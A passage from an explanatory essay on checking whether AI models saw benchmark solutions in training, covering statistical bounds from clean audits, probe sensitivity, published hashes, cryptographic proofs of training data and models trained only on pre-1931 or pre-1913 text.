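Nobody has yet tried the procedure on a leading model. Outsiders generally couldn't, because developers of closed models don't disclose which items were in the training data.

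### What a clean audit shows

An example shows how much depends on sensitivity. Suppose a tester checks 100 randomly chosen items from a large benchmark and the probe flags none. If a share c of the benchmark leaked and the probe detects a fraction s of leaked items, each item has a probability cs of being flagged. The probability of no flags is then (1 − cs)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when cs is about 0.03, so the 95% upper bound on the leaked share is

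c ≈ 3 / (100 × s)

| Sensitivity | 95% upper bound on the leaked share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% or less | 100% |

If a probe detects only 5% of leaked items, an audit could easily come back clean even if more than half of the benchmark had leaked. The tester can't raise this sensitivity by loosening the threshold, because a probe that wrongly flags 5% of unseen items would flag about five in a clean sample of 100.

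A probe's sensitivity is usually a guess. Researchers can measure it on open models with known leaks, but it varies with how many copies of the solution were in the training data, how they were worded and what training followed. A probe that finds 30% of exact copies in a small base model might find almost no reworded solutions in a reasoning model.

A bound on a benchmark's leaked share also says little about a single theorem, which may be among the items that leaked.

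*IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that generates research ideas from older literature, includes a small audit of whether the underlying models already knew the later papers. The researchers picked ten of those papers at random, gave each model only the titles and asked what the papers said. No model recognized any of them. Even if the test never missed a paper that a model knew, ten clean results would leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the share of later papers the model knew. The researchers acknowledge that asking about titles can't detect a model's memory of a method or a reworded result, and so can't rule out contamination.

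### What open data, statements and timestamps add

The most direct improvement is for developers to publish all of their training data. Outsiders could then search the data instead of inferring its contents from the model's behaviour. Their search could still miss the solution, and they would have to trust that the published data is what the developer used. Failing to find the solution in one open model's data is also not evidence about whether a closed model's data contains it.

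A developer can search its own private data and report the result. The report is more informative if the developer states which training stages it searched and what it counted as a match. "We found no shared run of 13 words" is a much narrower claim than "the model had never seen a solution". Even honest developers make mistakes, as the Soofi S consortium did with its reworded GPQA questions.

Test makers can offer better evidence about their own answers by publishing a timestamped commitment, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If the answer is short, the test maker needs to add random characters before hashing it, since otherwise anyone could recover "34" by hashing every number up to 100. Like First Proof's encrypted answers, a hash shows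 that the test maker had an answer by a certain date and didn't change it afterwards, but not that the test maker kept it secret or that nobody else had already published it.

A developer could do the same with a finished model by posting a hash of its parameters before the problems come out. The model could not have trained on solutions written after that date. This would remove the doubt about unannounced updates that affects tests on new contest problems. An auditor would have to confirm that the tested model matched the hash, and the model could still have trained on earlier solutions.

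### Proving what a model trained on

Cryptographic records could reduce the need to trust a developer's account. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, a procedure a developer can use to convince a verifier that certain data produced a model's parameters. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use. Another relies on models temporarily fitting recent training data slightly too well, which helps to show whether a particular item was included. The checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

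Showing that nothing else went into training is harder. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a chain of records that a developer can add to during training but can't alter later. A verifier can use it to ask whether an item was used or left out. If the developer publishes only the model's parameters, the method protects against the use of undeclared data but not against a false claim that an item was left out. Protecting against that claim requires the training data to be open too.

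Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might eventually allow such checks on private data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on one produced the other. Auditors can then ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as, in principle, how many documents share a 13-word sequence with a test problem. But proving a training run is far harder than proving a single answer from a model, because training is long, often involves randomness and requires vastly more computation.

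Even with a perfect record, an auditor could prove only what their calculation tests. If the data contained a proof in different notation, an exact-match query would correctly show that the original text was absent, even though the solution was there. The auditor would still need a reliable way to recognize equivalent solutions.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid much of this searching by training a model only on text from before a certain date. If nobody had solved a problem by then, the training data can't contain a solution, in any wording or language. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call these vintage language models in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Their own model has 13 billion parameters. Its training text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930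 thinks*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several other vintage models and adds some trained on Polish text from before 1918.

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from before 1931 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |

A training cutoff date can guarantee that a solution was absent only if the texts are dated correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that some later text got through extensive filtering. One cause was that catalogue data made later volumes of long-running periodicals look as if they were from before 1913. The researchers detected this partly by testing the model on later historical events, but a leaked mathematical idea would be harder to notice.

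Models trained only on old text are also far smaller than the leading models and have much less text to learn from. If one of them proved a theorem that nobody had proved before 1950, that would be strong evidence of independent work, provided the dates were right. But its failure wouldn't show that a leading model had needed to see the proof. The two models differ in size and training, and only the leading model has learned from later text, so the old-text model can't serve as the missing comparison model that membership inference requires.

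Testing models trained before an answer existed can show how well a model does without any memory of it. Arunkumar and Gangadharan gave models only a date and asked about past economic growth. Some models were trained on text from before that date, so their training data could not have included the outcome. They still reached an AUC of 0.64 because they had learned which kinds of dates and periods tend to go with strong growth. A tester who assumed that a model without the answer would score 0.5 would have mistaken that result for evidence of memory.
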